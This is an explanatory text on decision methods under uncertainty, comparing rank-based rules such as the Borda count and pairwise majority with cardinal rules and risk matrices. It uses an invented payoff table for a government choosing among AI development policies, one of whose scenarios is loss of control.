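# Ordinal and Cardinal Methods for Choosing a Policy When One Scenario Is Catastrophic

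## The decision problem: options, scenarios and one loss that cannot be undone

Decision theory studies how people choose between courses of action and how they ought to choose. Much of it concerns choice under uncertainty, where the result depends partly on facts that the decision-maker neither knows nor controls. Economists, statisticians, engineers and philosophers have proposed many methods for such choices since the middle of the twentieth century. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an early comparison of these methods by the axioms, or formal requirements, that each one meets.

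Some methods need only a ranking of the results from best to worst. Others need the size of the gaps between results, and some need probabilities as well. The difference matters a great deal when one possible result is a catastrophe. A ranking identifies the catastrophe as the worst result, but the ranking would be the same if the catastrophe were a thousand times as bad.

### The payoff table

Most of the methods start from the same kind of table. Each row is an option the decision-maker can choose, and each column is a scenario, a possible state of the world that the decision-maker cannot control. Each cell holds a payoff, a number for how good that option's result is in that scenario. Sven Ove Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994) gives the example of a traveller deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a payoff of 15 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a payoff of 0 in rain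 and 18 in dry weather, when the lighter suitcase is an advantage.

Decision theorists usually call the columns "states of nature". Hansson suggests that "scenario" might have been a better word, because the columns also cover what other people decide. In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern define a decision situation as a set of states S, a set of consequences C and a set of acts A, where each act is a function from S to C. A utility function u assigns a value to each consequence, so the payoff of option a in scenario s is u(a(s)).

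The format simplifies real decisions in at least two ways. First, it requires a complete list of mutually exclusive options. Hansson points out that real lists are often unfinished. For example, the safest way to dispose of nuclear waste may be one that nobody has discovered yet. Second, the analyst decides how finely to divide the future into scenarios. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, the economist Eric Maskin (1979) lists as one possible requirement that a method's choice should not change when one scenario is split into several with identical payoffs. A rule that gives every scenario equal probability fails this requirement.

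### Three AI policies and four futures

In the running example, a government must choose a policy on the most advanced AI. The numbers are all invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The government has three options. Under Accelerate, developers build as fast as they can. Under Licence, development goes ahead under conditions that can halt it. Under Moratorium, development stops.

There are four scenarios. In Safe, advanced AI is controllable and highly useful. In Rivalry, other states push ahead, so falling behind is damaging. In Plateau, progress stalls and little depends on the policy. In Loss of control, developers cannot control advanced AI, and building it can end in a total loss.

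| Option | Safe | Rivalry | Plateau | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 60 | 20 | −L |
| Licence | 80 | 50 | 15 | −0.3L |
| Moratorium | 10 | −40 | 5 | −0.05L |

L, the tail magnitude, is the size of the loss in the catastrophic outcome. It is 1,000 unless stated otherwise, so the last column is −1,000, −300 and −50.

Unlike the entries in the other three columns, each entry in that column is L multiplied by the chance of total loss if Loss of control is the true scenario. That chance is 100% under Accelerate, 30% under Licence and 5% under Moratorium. The entry of −300 represents a 30% chance of losing 1,000 and a 70% chance of no loss, which counts as 0. These chances are separate from the probability of the scenario itself, which the table does not specify. If the government gave Loss of control a probability of 10%, the overall chance of total loss under Licence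 would be 3%.

Policy papers describe real choices in similar terms, but without numerical payoffs. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers whether heads of government should sign a treaty against work that materially advances toward artificial superintelligence, and lists the consequences of each possible error. If governments wrongly continue, the result is human extinction. If a nation wrongly halts, it forgoes economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind nations that stay outside the treaty. These last two losses appear in the Moratorium row as its low payoff in Safe and its negative payoff in Rivalry. Whether anyone has to estimate the size of the losses depends on the method chosen.

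### Dominance

Sometimes the table alone is enough to choose between two options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and strictly better in at least one. Maskin also states a more demanding version, in which the better option must be strictly better in every scenario. Both versions use only the order of the payoffs within each column, so they require no probabilities and no comparison of payoffs across scenarios. This is why almost every method satisfies dominance in some form.

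In the running example, no option dominates any other. Accelerate ranks first, Licence second and Moratorium third in Safe, Rivalry and Plateau. In Loss of control, the order is reversed for every positive value of L. Without that scenario, Accelerate would dominate both other options, so any case for Licence or Moratorium has to rest on how bad Loss of control would be or how seriously to take it.

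### Missing probabilities

The standard classification of what a decision-maker knows comes from a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, which Hansson quotes. Under certainty, each action has one known result. Under risk, each action has several possible results with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or have no meaning. Hansson objects that most decisions fall between risk and uncertainty. When he left home without an umbrella, he did not know the probability of rain, but he knew it was between 5% and 99%.

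Researchers in planning and engineering also use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which people do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities or the model. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, cite a reference work's definition, under which people can list several plausible alternatives "without being able to rank the alternatives in terms of perceived likelihood". They also describe a scheme that classifies uncertainty by its location, which may be the choice of which parts of the world belong in the model, the equations, or the values of the parameters. People may be confident about one of these and very unsure about another.

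Writers on advanced AI also apply the term to their subject. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of a loss-of-control scenario only weakly plausible, but still treats policy as a problem of deep uncertainty and asymmetric risk. It argues that the issue is whether the uncertainty is large enough to deserve sustained analysis, which is easier to establish than that catastrophe is likely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments facing deep uncertainty choose which capabilities to build by two criteria: how useful a capability is over a wide range of futures, and whether it protects cheaply against the worst of them. In the running example, the first criterion concerns all four columns and the second concerns the last one. The two criteria can conflict, since an option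 may do well in most futures and offer no protection in the worst.

The running example is less uncertain than a real decision under deep uncertainty. Its four scenarios have no agreed probabilities, but the list of scenarios, the payoffs and the chances of total loss within the last column are fixed. In a real decision, people would dispute all three.

### A loss with no second try

A loss is unrecoverable if no later decision can restore what was lost. A company that loses a tenth of its capital can earn it back, and a regulator that sets a limit too high can lower it next year. After an unrecoverable loss, the decision maker cannot try again, so the loss cannot be averaged out over repeated tries. This lack of averaging bears directly on the choice of method.

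Hansson explains that averages are persuasive in ordinary policy because chance variations largely cancel out over many events. If a region expects 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, about 100 more people really will die each year under the optional rule. Chance variations don't cancel out in a single choice, such as one between a 0.001 chance of an event that kills 50 people and a 0.1 chance of an event that kills one. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow the averages if the choice stands alone. There can be a good reason if the choice belongs to a large group of decisions under one rule. He argues that this reason doesn't apply to nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, because no group of decisions is large enough to level out the effect.

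This removes one argument for averaging, but not the others. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four axioms chooses as if maximizing an average of utilities, and their proof does not depend on repetition. One of the axioms, Continuity, affects how a catastrophe can be represented. It implies that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking for some modest gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many people reject this when the bad outcome is their own death and the gain is $10, but that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

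Using a finite L in the payoff table means assuming that Continuity holds for the total loss. Someone who thinks that no gain could justify even the smallest chance of human extinction would need a different kind of entry in the last column, because no finite number can represent that view.

### Order and size

Ordinal information is only the order of the results, from best to worse. Cardinal information includes the size of the differences between them. The clearest way to tell the two apart is to check which changes to the numbers preserve the information.

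Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves ordinal information unchanged. For example, if we replace −1,000, −300 and −50 in the last column at L = 1,000 with −60, −55 and −50, all twelve cells of the table keep the same order, from Accelerate in Safe at the top to Accelerate in Loss of control at the bottom. The two tables contain the same ordinal information, although the gap between Accelerate and Moratorium in the last column has shrunk from 950 to 10.

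The same point holds for L. Within the last column, every positive L produces the same order. If we rank all twelve cells together, the order depends on L when L is small, because the losses can fall above or below the only other negative payoff, the −40 for Moratorium in Rivalry. Once L passes 800, even Moratorium's −0.05L is below −40, and the order stops changing. A table with L at 1,000 therefore holds the same ordinal information as one with L at a billion.

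With cardinal information, only the unit and the zero point can be changed without altering what the scale represents. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* shows how such a scale can arise from choices between gambles. A person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok must then count as 0.75 if Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, or as 4 if Amsterdam counts as 1 and Cardiff as 5. On both scales, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

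The procedure gives L a concrete meaning. Suppose a government is indifferent between a payoff of 0 for certain and a gamble with probability p of total loss and probability 1 − p of the payoff 100. On a cardinal scale the two must have equal value:

0 = (1 − p) × 100 − p × L, so p = 100 / (100 + L).

At L = 1,000, p is 1/11, so a government would accept about a 9% chance of total loss in return for a 91% chance of the best result in the table. Many people would find that reckless if total loss meant extinction. A government that would tolerate only one chance in a million needs an L of about 100 million. An L of 1,000 is convenient for showing how the methods work, but it is low for the worst catastrophes that people discuss.

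The reason to collect such numbers is that averages computed from an ordinal scale are unreliable. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) shows this with two equally plausible scenarios and four results ranked from best to worst. One option can lead to the best or the worst result, the other to one of the two in the middle. Scoring the results 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 gives the first option an average of 0.6 and the second 0.5. Scoring them 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 gives averages of 0.4 and 0.5, which reverses the preference even though both sets of scores rank the results in the same order.

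Fargier and Perny respond by giving up averages. They require that the preference between two options depend only on which does better in each scenario, and they prove that, given some background conditions, only one family of rules meets this requirement. A decision-maker who follows such a rule compares the likelihood of the scenarios that favour each option. To choose between Accelerate and Licence, they compare the likelihood of Safe, Rivalry and Plateau together with that of Loss of control, without using L.

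The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, takes the opposite view, that magnitudes matter. A moderate climate policy costs less now but allows more damage later than an aggressive one, and he thinks nobody can choose well between them just by noting this trade-off. Yet he has also long criticized what he calls incredible certitude, the habit of reporting exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions.

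The decision in the running example is a trade-off between gains in three scenarios and a loss in the fourth, so a method that leaves out the size of that loss, L, leaves out half of the trade-off. But nobody has measured L, and a figure such as 1,000 can look much more certain than it is. A range for L, or the value of L at which the choice changes, is easier to defend than a single figure.

### Comparing one scenario with another

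The Safe column contains a payoff of 10, and the Plateau column contains a payoff of 5. The 10 can be called better than the 5 only if payoffs are comparable across scenarios. This is a separate question from the order and size of payoffs within a scenario, because people may know the size of every gap inside each column and still have no common measure for the columns.

Maskin translates the problem into social choice, the theory of how a group should decide, by treating each scenario as an individual and each payoff as that individual's welfare. Comparing a payoff in Safe with one in Plateau then resembles comparing one person's welfare with another's, which decision theorists do not regard as meaningful without further assumptions. A single decision-maker has an easier task than a society, since one person values all the cells. But it is still a substantive assumption that a result is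 worth the same in every scenario. For example, a given gain in military strength may be worth much more in Rivalry than in Plateau.

A method can compare levels across columns or gaps within a column, and a change to the table can preserve one kind of comparison without preserving the other. Suppose an analyst moves the zero point of the last column by adding 1,000 to each entry, making them 0, 700 and 950. The gaps within the column stay the same, so Moratorium is still 950 better than Accelerate there. But the worst cell in the table is now Moratorium in Rivalry, at −40. A method that compares levels across columns may now recommend a different option, while a method that uses only the gaps within each column will not. The earlier change, which turned −1,000 into −60, preserved every comparison of levels but distorted the gaps.

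Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, found that this problem affects the axiomatic justifications for maximin and minimax regret. They take a firm facing a recession or a boom, where every possible profit in the recession is below every possible profit in the boom. Milnor's axioms usually single out maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. When the two ranges of payoffs don't overlap, the axioms are equally consistent with ignoring the recession and judging options by the boom alone. The justification for minimax regret, a rule based on payoff differences, also requires some overlap.

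The running example has such a gap, since at L = 1,000 the best payoff in Loss of control (−50) is below the worst payoff in any other scenario (−40). The example therefore assumes full comparability, meaning that all twelve cells share one unit and one zero point. Readers who doubt this assumption have reason to doubt any recommendation that depends on it.

### What each method needs

Decision rules differ in the information they need. According to Hansson, maximin needs only preferences, meaning the order of outcomes, while minimax regret needs utilities. Chu and Halpern note that maximin works on any completely ordered scale, whereas regret involves subtraction. When Maskin reworked the axioms for payoffs that carry only order, they still supported maximin, given a sufficiently fine-grained set of possible results, but not the rule that averages all scenarios with equal weight.

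The table sorts five methods in the same way. Its last column lists the payoff changes that cannot affect each method's choice, which is the most direct test of what information a method uses.

| Method | Needs from the payoffs | Needs besides | Changes that cannot affect the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based scoring: add up points for each option's place in each scenario | Order within each scenario | Points for each place | A separate order-preserving rescaling of each column |
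| Maximin: choose the option whose worst payoff is best | Order across all cells | Nothing | One order-preserving rescaling of the whole table |
| Minimax regret: choose the option whose largest shortfall from the best available payoff is smallest | Differences that are comparable across scenarios | The full list of options | A new unit for the whole table; a constant added to any column |
| Info-gap analysis: find how wrong the best estimate can be before an option falls below a required level | Payoffs that can be set against that critical level | A model, a best estimate and the critical level | A new unit and zero point for payoffs, model and critical level together |
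| Expected value: multiply each payoff by its probability and add up | Differences that are comparable across scenarios | A probability for each scenario | A new unit for the whole table; a constant added to any column |

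## Adding up ranks across scenarios

Rank-based scoring needs less information about the payoffs than the other methods in the table. When the points for each place are equally spaced, this is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in 1781. Options earn points for their place in each scenario, as candidates do for their place on each voter's list.

### Points and pairwise contests

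With three options, first place in a scenario earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. An option's points in a scenario therefore equal the number of options that do worse there.

| Option | Safe | Rivalry | Plateau | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Licence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Accelerate wins regardless of L. The totals are 6, 4 and 2 whether L is 100 or one trillion. At L = 100, the loss under Accelerate is as large as its gain in Safe. At one trillion, the loss is ten billion times that gain.

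A related method, pairwise majority, compares two options at a time and prefers the one that does better in more scenarios. In the running example, Accelerate beats both Licence and Moratorium by three scenarios to one, and Licence beats Moratorium by the same margin. Adding the margins of an option's wins and subtracting the margins of its losses gives its Borda count on a different scale. Accelerate scores 2 + 2 = 4, Licence −2 + 2 = 0 and Moratorium −2 − 2 = −4, so the ranking is the same.

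Pairwise majority and the Borda count can favour different options. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book on how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, illustrates this with a tennis tournament in which everyone plays everyone. One player wins every match, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Another loses to that player by two points and beats everybody else in straight sets. Pairwise majority favours the first player, and the Borda count favours the second.

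Pairwise majority is a special case of likely dominance, the rule that Fargier and Perny derived, which compares the likelihood of the scenarios that favour each option. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, place this rule and expected utility in one general model, where the decision-maker judges how much better one option is than the other in each scenario and then combines these judgements. They conclude that the main distinguishing feature of likely dominance is how crudely it compares such differences, since it records only whether an option is better, equal or worse. In the running example, Accelerate is 15 better than Moratorium in Plateau and 950 worse in Loss of control (at L = 1,000), but each difference counts as one scenario.

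### Splitting a scenario

Suppose the official drafting the table finds Loss of control too vague and splits it into three scenarios: a system escapes from a laboratory, a widely used commercial system stops obeying its operators, and a military system stops obeying its operators. The policies rank the same in each as in the original column, so each scenario gives 2 points to Moratorium, 1 to Licence and none to Accelerate.

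| Loss-of-control columns | Accelerate | Licence | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

All the options tie with three variants, but Moratorium wins with four. Pairwise majority also shifts from 3–3 ties to 4–3 wins for Moratorium when the fourth variant is added. The options, the payoffs and the danger stay the same throughout, and only the layout of the table changes.

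Like the equal-probability rule, the Borda count violates what TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call column duplication, the requirement that splitting a scenario should not change the choice. Each column counts once, so a scenario's weight depends on how many columns it fills rather than on its probability.

Giving every scenario equal weight would be harmless if people listed scenarios in proportion to their likelihood, but they rarely do. *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning* (Stewart, French and Rios, 2013) describes several ways of choosing scenarios. In the tradition that began at the oil company Shell, planners write a few coherent stories about the outside world as background for discussing strategy. A British government toolkit suggests three or four. Other analysts choose a small set of futures that covers the range of possibilities well,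 much as a scientist spaces out the conditions of an experiment. Either way, the number of scenarios depends on what is convenient to discuss or calculate.

The obvious repair is to weight the columns. Let w be the weight on Loss of control, and let the other three scenarios share the remaining 1 − w. The average points are then:

- Accelerate: 2(1 − w)
- Licence: (1 − w) + w = 1
- Moratorium: 2w

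Accelerate wins if w is below one half, and Moratorium wins if it is above. Splitting Loss of control into variants no longer changes the result, provided that the variants share w between them. But the weights now act as probabilities, which people facing deep uncertainty do not have or do not agree on. The size of the loss, L, also still has no effect on the choice. A government that sets w at 49% chooses Accelerate even if L is a trillion, and one that sets w at 51% chooses Moratorium even if L is 1.

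Licence never wins outright at any weight. It comes second in every scenario, so it always scores 1 point, and the other two scores always average 1, so at least one of them matches or beats it. This result depends on the points being equally spaced. If second place earned 1.5 points instead of 1, Licence would win whenever w lay between one quarter and three quarters. The method therefore relies on an assumption about the size of the gaps between options, although it is meant to use only the options' order. Scored categories, such as those in risk matrices, have the same problem.

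### Adding options that nobody would choose

The Borda count also depends on the list of options. Suppose the government adds three versions of Licence, each with a little more paperwork than the last and therefore slightly worse in every scenario. Nobody would choose them, because the original Licence dominates them all.

There are now six options, and first place earns 5 points. Accelerate still comes first in Safe, Rivalry and Plateau and last in Loss of control, so it has 15 points. Licence earns 4 points for second place in each of the four scenarios, so it wins with 16. The inferior versions help Licence because they rank between it and Accelerate in Loss of control. They add three points to Licence's lead there and nothing to Accelerate's lead in the other three scenarios.

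Supporters of a moratorium could do the same by adding five slightly worse versions of Moratorium, which would give the original 22 points, against 21 for Accelerate and 19 for Licence.

These cases violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others. Minimax regret can also violate it, though through payoff differences rather than ranks. Under pairwise majority, Accelerate still beats Licence by three scenarios to one, however many other versions of Licence are added.

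Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda count "highly and implausibly sensitive" to inferior options and to near-copies of options (clones, in voting theory). He attributes this to the method comparing each option with every other and weighting all the comparisons equally. He proposes letting the weights depend on the preferences themselves.

### Majority cycles

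Pairwise majority has a different weakness, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. It cannot appear in the running example, because the scenarios there contain only two rankings, one the reverse of the other. Fargier and Perny illustrate it with three equally likely scenarios, three options and three possible results.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
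| F | best | middle | worst |
| G | middle | worst | best |
| H | worst | best | middle |

F does better than G in scenarios 1 and 2, G does better than H in scenarios 1 and 3, and H does better than F in scenarios 2 and 3. Each option loses to another by two scenarios to one, so the method has no winner.

If a committee settles the matter by holding two contests in a row, the order of the contests decides the result, because the option that sits out the first contest wins. If F meets G first, F wins and then loses to H. If G meets H first, G wins and then loses to F. If H meets F first, H wins and then loses to G.

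The Borda count gives F, G and H 3 points each, but removing an option breaks the tie. F beats G if H is removed, and G beats H if F is removed.

Unequal likelihoods can remove the cycle. Fargier and Perny also try probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give the ranking F, G, H. The first scenario is more likely than the other two together, so when two options differ in that scenario, the one that does better there ranks higher.

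### Arrow's theorem with scenarios as voters

Other methods of combining rankings share these difficulties. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into one overall ranking can meet four modest-seeming conditions at once. Maskin (2022) sets out these conditions for elections in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, and each has a counterpart for a payoff table.

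| Condition | In an election | In a payoff table |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every possible set of voters' rankings | The method works for every possible set of rankings across the scenarios |
| Pareto principle | If every voter prefers x to y, x ranks above y | An option that does better in every scenario ranks higher |
| Non-dictatorship | No single voter's preference always decides | No single scenario always decides |
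| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y | The order of two options depends only on which does better in each scenario |

Arrow's independence condition differs slightly from the one above because he takes the list of candidates as fixed. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, states it as a comparison of two elections. If every voter's preference between two candidates is the same in both elections, the two results must put those candidates in the same order.

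The Borda count fails this condition. Pairwise majority meets it but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, so it does not work for every set of rankings. A government that always followed the ranking in Loss of control would have a consistent method, but that scenario would be a dictator in Arrow's sense. Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use just the order within each scenario, so it does not apply to methods such as maximin that also compare payoffs across scenarios.

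Fargier and Perny proved a version of the result directly for scenarios. They start from the fourth condition, which also underlies likely dominance, and add two assumptions. The first is that strict preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers F to G and G to H also prefers F to H. The second is that there are at least three results of different value. Together, these imply that exactly one group of scenarios controls the choice. An option that does better in every scenario in the group is preferred, whatever happens in the others. If scenarios in the group disagree, the decision-maker has no strict preference. Social choice theorists call this arrangement an oligarchy.

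In the running example, Moratorium wins if the controlling group is Loss of control alone, and Accelerate wins if the group leaves out Loss of control. If the group contains Loss of control and at least one other scenario, the method doesn't select an option. When no scenario is more likely than another, the group contains all of them and the method reduces to dominance, which doesn't rank these options. None of these results depends on L.

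If the ranking must also be complete, with no pair of options left unranked, the controlling group shrinks to one scenario, which the decision-maker must regard as more plausible than all the others together. The others only break ties, in order of plausibility. Dubois, Fargier, Prade and colleagues (2002), in *Qualitative decision theory*, likewise found that this purely ordinal approach, though intuitively appealing, conflicts with representing uncertainty by probabilities. Combining the two produces paradoxes like those of voting.

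Fargier and Perny looked for ways to avoid this problem. Letting the order of results differ from one scenario to another does not help. Requiring only that preferences contain no cycles also fails, because some scenario still has an absolute veto. Their most promising approach is to drop the fourth condition and judge each option against a reference point, such as a level the decision-maker hopes to reach in each scenario. The better option is the one more likely to reach it.

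Suppose the government's level is −100 in every scenario. At L = 1,000, Moratorium reaches it in all four scenarios, while Accelerate and Licence miss it in Loss of control, so Moratorium wins. The size of the loss now matters, but only by determining whether a payoff reaches the level. Once L passes 2,000, Moratorium also misses the level in Loss of control, so all three options reach it in the same three scenarios and tie.

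### The case for ranks

Ranks are useful when the sizes of the payoffs are in doubt, partly because they need no common scale across scenarios. A government that cannot say how a payoff in Rivalry compares with one in Plateau can still rank its options in each. The Borda count uses only these rankings, so adding a constant to every payoff in one scenario does not change the choice. The TU Delft slides call this requirement bonus invariance.

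Ranks also discourage invented precision. Experts who disagree about whether L is a thousand or a billion may all agree that Accelerate is the worst option if control fails. Maskin notes that a claimed ranking is easy to test by offering people the choice and seeing which option they take. He knows of no way to test the strength of a preference except by offering people gambles, and he doubts that attitudes to risk measure that strength.

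Adding up ranks also gives some protection against exaggeration. In the running example, one scenario can move an option by at most 2 points, however large L is said to be. Rules that use only a chosen percentile of the outcomes are similarly insensitive to extreme values. The drawback is that a loss that really is enormous has no more influence than an exaggerated one. The protection also covers only the payoffs, so someone can still get the result they want by dividing a scenario or adding options.

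Danielson and Ekenberg (2022), in *Comparing Cardinal and Ordinal Ranking in MCDM Methods*, studied how much is lost by using ranks alone in decisions with several criteria, where the analyst needs both weights for the criteria and values for the options. Replacing sizes with ranks did much less harm for the weights than for the values. If this finding carries over to scenarios, ranking the scenarios by likelihood does less harm than ranking the payoffs, which is what the Borda count does.

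Maskin also defends the Borda count because positions in a ranking give some indication of how strong a preference is. Suppose 45% of voters rank three candidates x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, x beats y by 245 to 210. If the first group moves z to the bottom, y beats x by 255 to 245, although no voter has changed how they rank x against y. Arrow's condition forbids such a reversal. Maskin thinks it is reasonable, because a voter who puts another candidate between x and y probably prefers one to the other more strongly.

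He therefore weakens the condition so that the order of x and y may depend on how many candidates each voter places between them, as well as on which of the two each voter prefers. He proves that the Borda count is the only method that meets this weaker condition, Arrow's first condition, a mild consistency requirement, and three axioms that characterize majority rule.

The argument is weaker for scenarios than for voters. Maskin makes the inference exact for the case where the candidates' values are independent random draws from the same distribution, but the options in a policy table are written by people. The three inferior versions of Licence put three places between Licence and Accelerate in Loss of control, but they give no information about the size of the loss. Maskin also has an axiom that all voters count equally, which is a principle of fairness between people. Nobody has a duty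 to be fair to scenarios, yet applying the axiom to them would give Safe and Loss of control the same influence however likely each is.

### Moral theories without a common scale

The most developed philosophical case for the Borda count comes from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who consider a person unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory serves as a scenario, weighted by the person's degree of belief in it, or credence. The lack of a scale is hard to dispute here. Some theories may only rank acts. Kant's view ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord see no sense in asking which gap is larger. Theories that do measure gaps may still lack a shared unit. When killing one person would save fifty, a theory based on rights forbids it and utilitarianism requires it, and there is no obvious way to say whether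 more is at stake under one theory or the other.

Several philosophers had concluded that a person in this position can only follow the theory they find most likely. One case against this view is a judge who must convict a man she thinks innocent, call a retrial, or acquit him and set off a deadly riot. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks these options convict, retrial, acquit, 34% in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 31% in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Following the most likely theory means convicting, but every theory ranks the retrial first or second, and theories with 65% of her credence rank conviction last. If each option gets one point for every option ranked below it, the credence-weighted Borda scores are 134 for the retrial, 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction.

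Pairwise majority also favours the retrial, so preferring the Borda count requires another reason. The reason given is updating consistency, the requirement that when a person becomes more confident in a theory, the overall ranking should not become worse by that theory's standards. Applied to scenarios, a government that comes to think Loss of control more likely should not switch to an option that does worse in it.

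Methods that extend pairwise majority to cases with cycles fail this test. One of them chooses the option whose largest pairwise defeat is smallest. In one example, a military commander has four options, A to D, and divides her credence between five theories. When her credence in the fifth theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the method switches from D to B, even though that theory ranks D above B. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that such reversals can occur under every method that always selects an option that beats each of the others in pairwise comparison, whenever one exists. In the same example, the Borda count switches from A to D, which the fifth theory ranks above A.

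The last step in the defence is the cancellation axiom, under which all the options are equally good choices if, for every pair, the person thinks each is equally likely to be better. H. Peyton Young showed in 1974 that the Borda count is the only points-based method that satisfies this axiom.

The paper considers an objection to this axiom. Suppose a person has 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in C, B, A. Some people would choose B as the safe compromise, but cancellation makes all three equal. The running example has this structure when w is one half, with Licence as the compromise. The paper's reply is that someone who is neutral about risk when the sizes of the differences between options are known should also be neutral when only the order is known. A government that puts special weight on avoiding an unrecoverable loss will not accept the premise of risk neutrality.

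### Objections to the Borda defence

*Moral Uncertainty* also shows that copying an option can change which option wins. In a variant of the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people, and a bystander can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train towards one person, or push a man into its path. With the credences in the example, flicking the switch wins. If the switch can move left or right with the same effect, flicking it counts as two options, and doing nothing wins. *Moral Uncertainty* calls this dependence "bizarre". Its solution gives each option a size, or measure, and scores an option by the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. The two ways of flicking the switch share the size of the original option, so the scores do not change.

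The same repair works in the running example. Let Accelerate, Moratorium and the whole Licence family each have a size of one third, with the family's third divided equally among its four versions. Accelerate then scores 4/3 and the original Licence scores 1, so Accelerate wins again. But this requires someone to decide that the four versions are one option. If all six options have equal sizes, Licence wins as before. Whether two versions are one option is easy to settle when they are moving a switch left and moving it right, and much harder when they are licensing schemes with different thresholds for halting development.

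The Borda count's result can also change when a losing option is removed. In another of the book's cases, a manager has three applicants and three moral views, with 30% credence in the ranking A, B, C, 30% in B, C, A and 40% in C, A, B. The Borda count selects C. If A withdraws, B beats C by 60% to 40%. The book leaves open how serious this is. Scoring each option against all conceivable options, instead of only the available ones, would avoid the problem, but nobody could calculate such a score.

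A different problem arises over a series of choices. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that methods which avoid comparing values between theories, including the Borda count, can prescribe choices that together are worse by the standards of every theory. For example, a government might vote on three separate measures under three equally weighted scenarios. Each measure gains 1 in two scenarios and loses 10 in the third, with the loss falling in a different scenario each time. Each measure beats doing nothing by two scenarios to one, so the government adopts all three and ends up with a net loss of 8 in every scenario.

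The most important objection to the Borda count when one loss is catastrophic is that it ignores the size of the gaps between options. *Moral Uncertainty* accepts this objection and recommends the Borda count only when theories give nothing but an order. Its example uses two equally likely theories that do measure gaps. One gives options A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 90 and 100. B is close to the best on both, but the Borda count ranks all three equally. The book describes this as throwing away information that the decision-maker has. If the values also share a common scale, it recommends taking their average weighted by credence. The running example assumes full comparability, so the book's argument would not support the Borda count there.

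They propose variance voting for theories that measure gaps between options but share no unit. This method rescales each theory's values so that every theory has the same variance, a measure of spread, and then takes the weighted average. Applied to the four scenarios with equal weights, it gives Licence a total of 1.67, Accelerate 1.47 and Moratorium −3.13. Licence wins because it is close to the best option in Safe, Rivalry and Loss of control, which the Borda count misses because it uses only ranks. But every entry in the last column is a multiple of L, so the rescaling cancels L, and the totals are the same whether L is 100 or a trillion.

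## Risk matrices, heat maps and policy scorecards

The Borda count and other purely ordinal methods ignore the size of a loss, but scoring by ordered categories keeps some of that information. An analyst places each hazard in one band for likelihood and one for severity, often numbered 1 to 5, and reads the priority from the cell where the two bands meet. The grid is called a risk matrix, or often a heat map if its cells are coloured green, yellow and red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found risk matrices used in fields from terrorism and climate risk to highway construction.

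Many users then multiply the two band numbers to get a single score, which *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* describes as the traditional method.

### Multiplying labels

Suppose a government uses these bands:

| Label | Likelihood per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1% | below $1 million |
| 2 | 1% to 3% | $1 million to $100 million |
| 3 | 3% to 10% | $100 million to $10 billion |
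| 4 | 10% to 30% | $10 billion to $1 trillion |
| 5 | 30% or more | $1 trillion or more |

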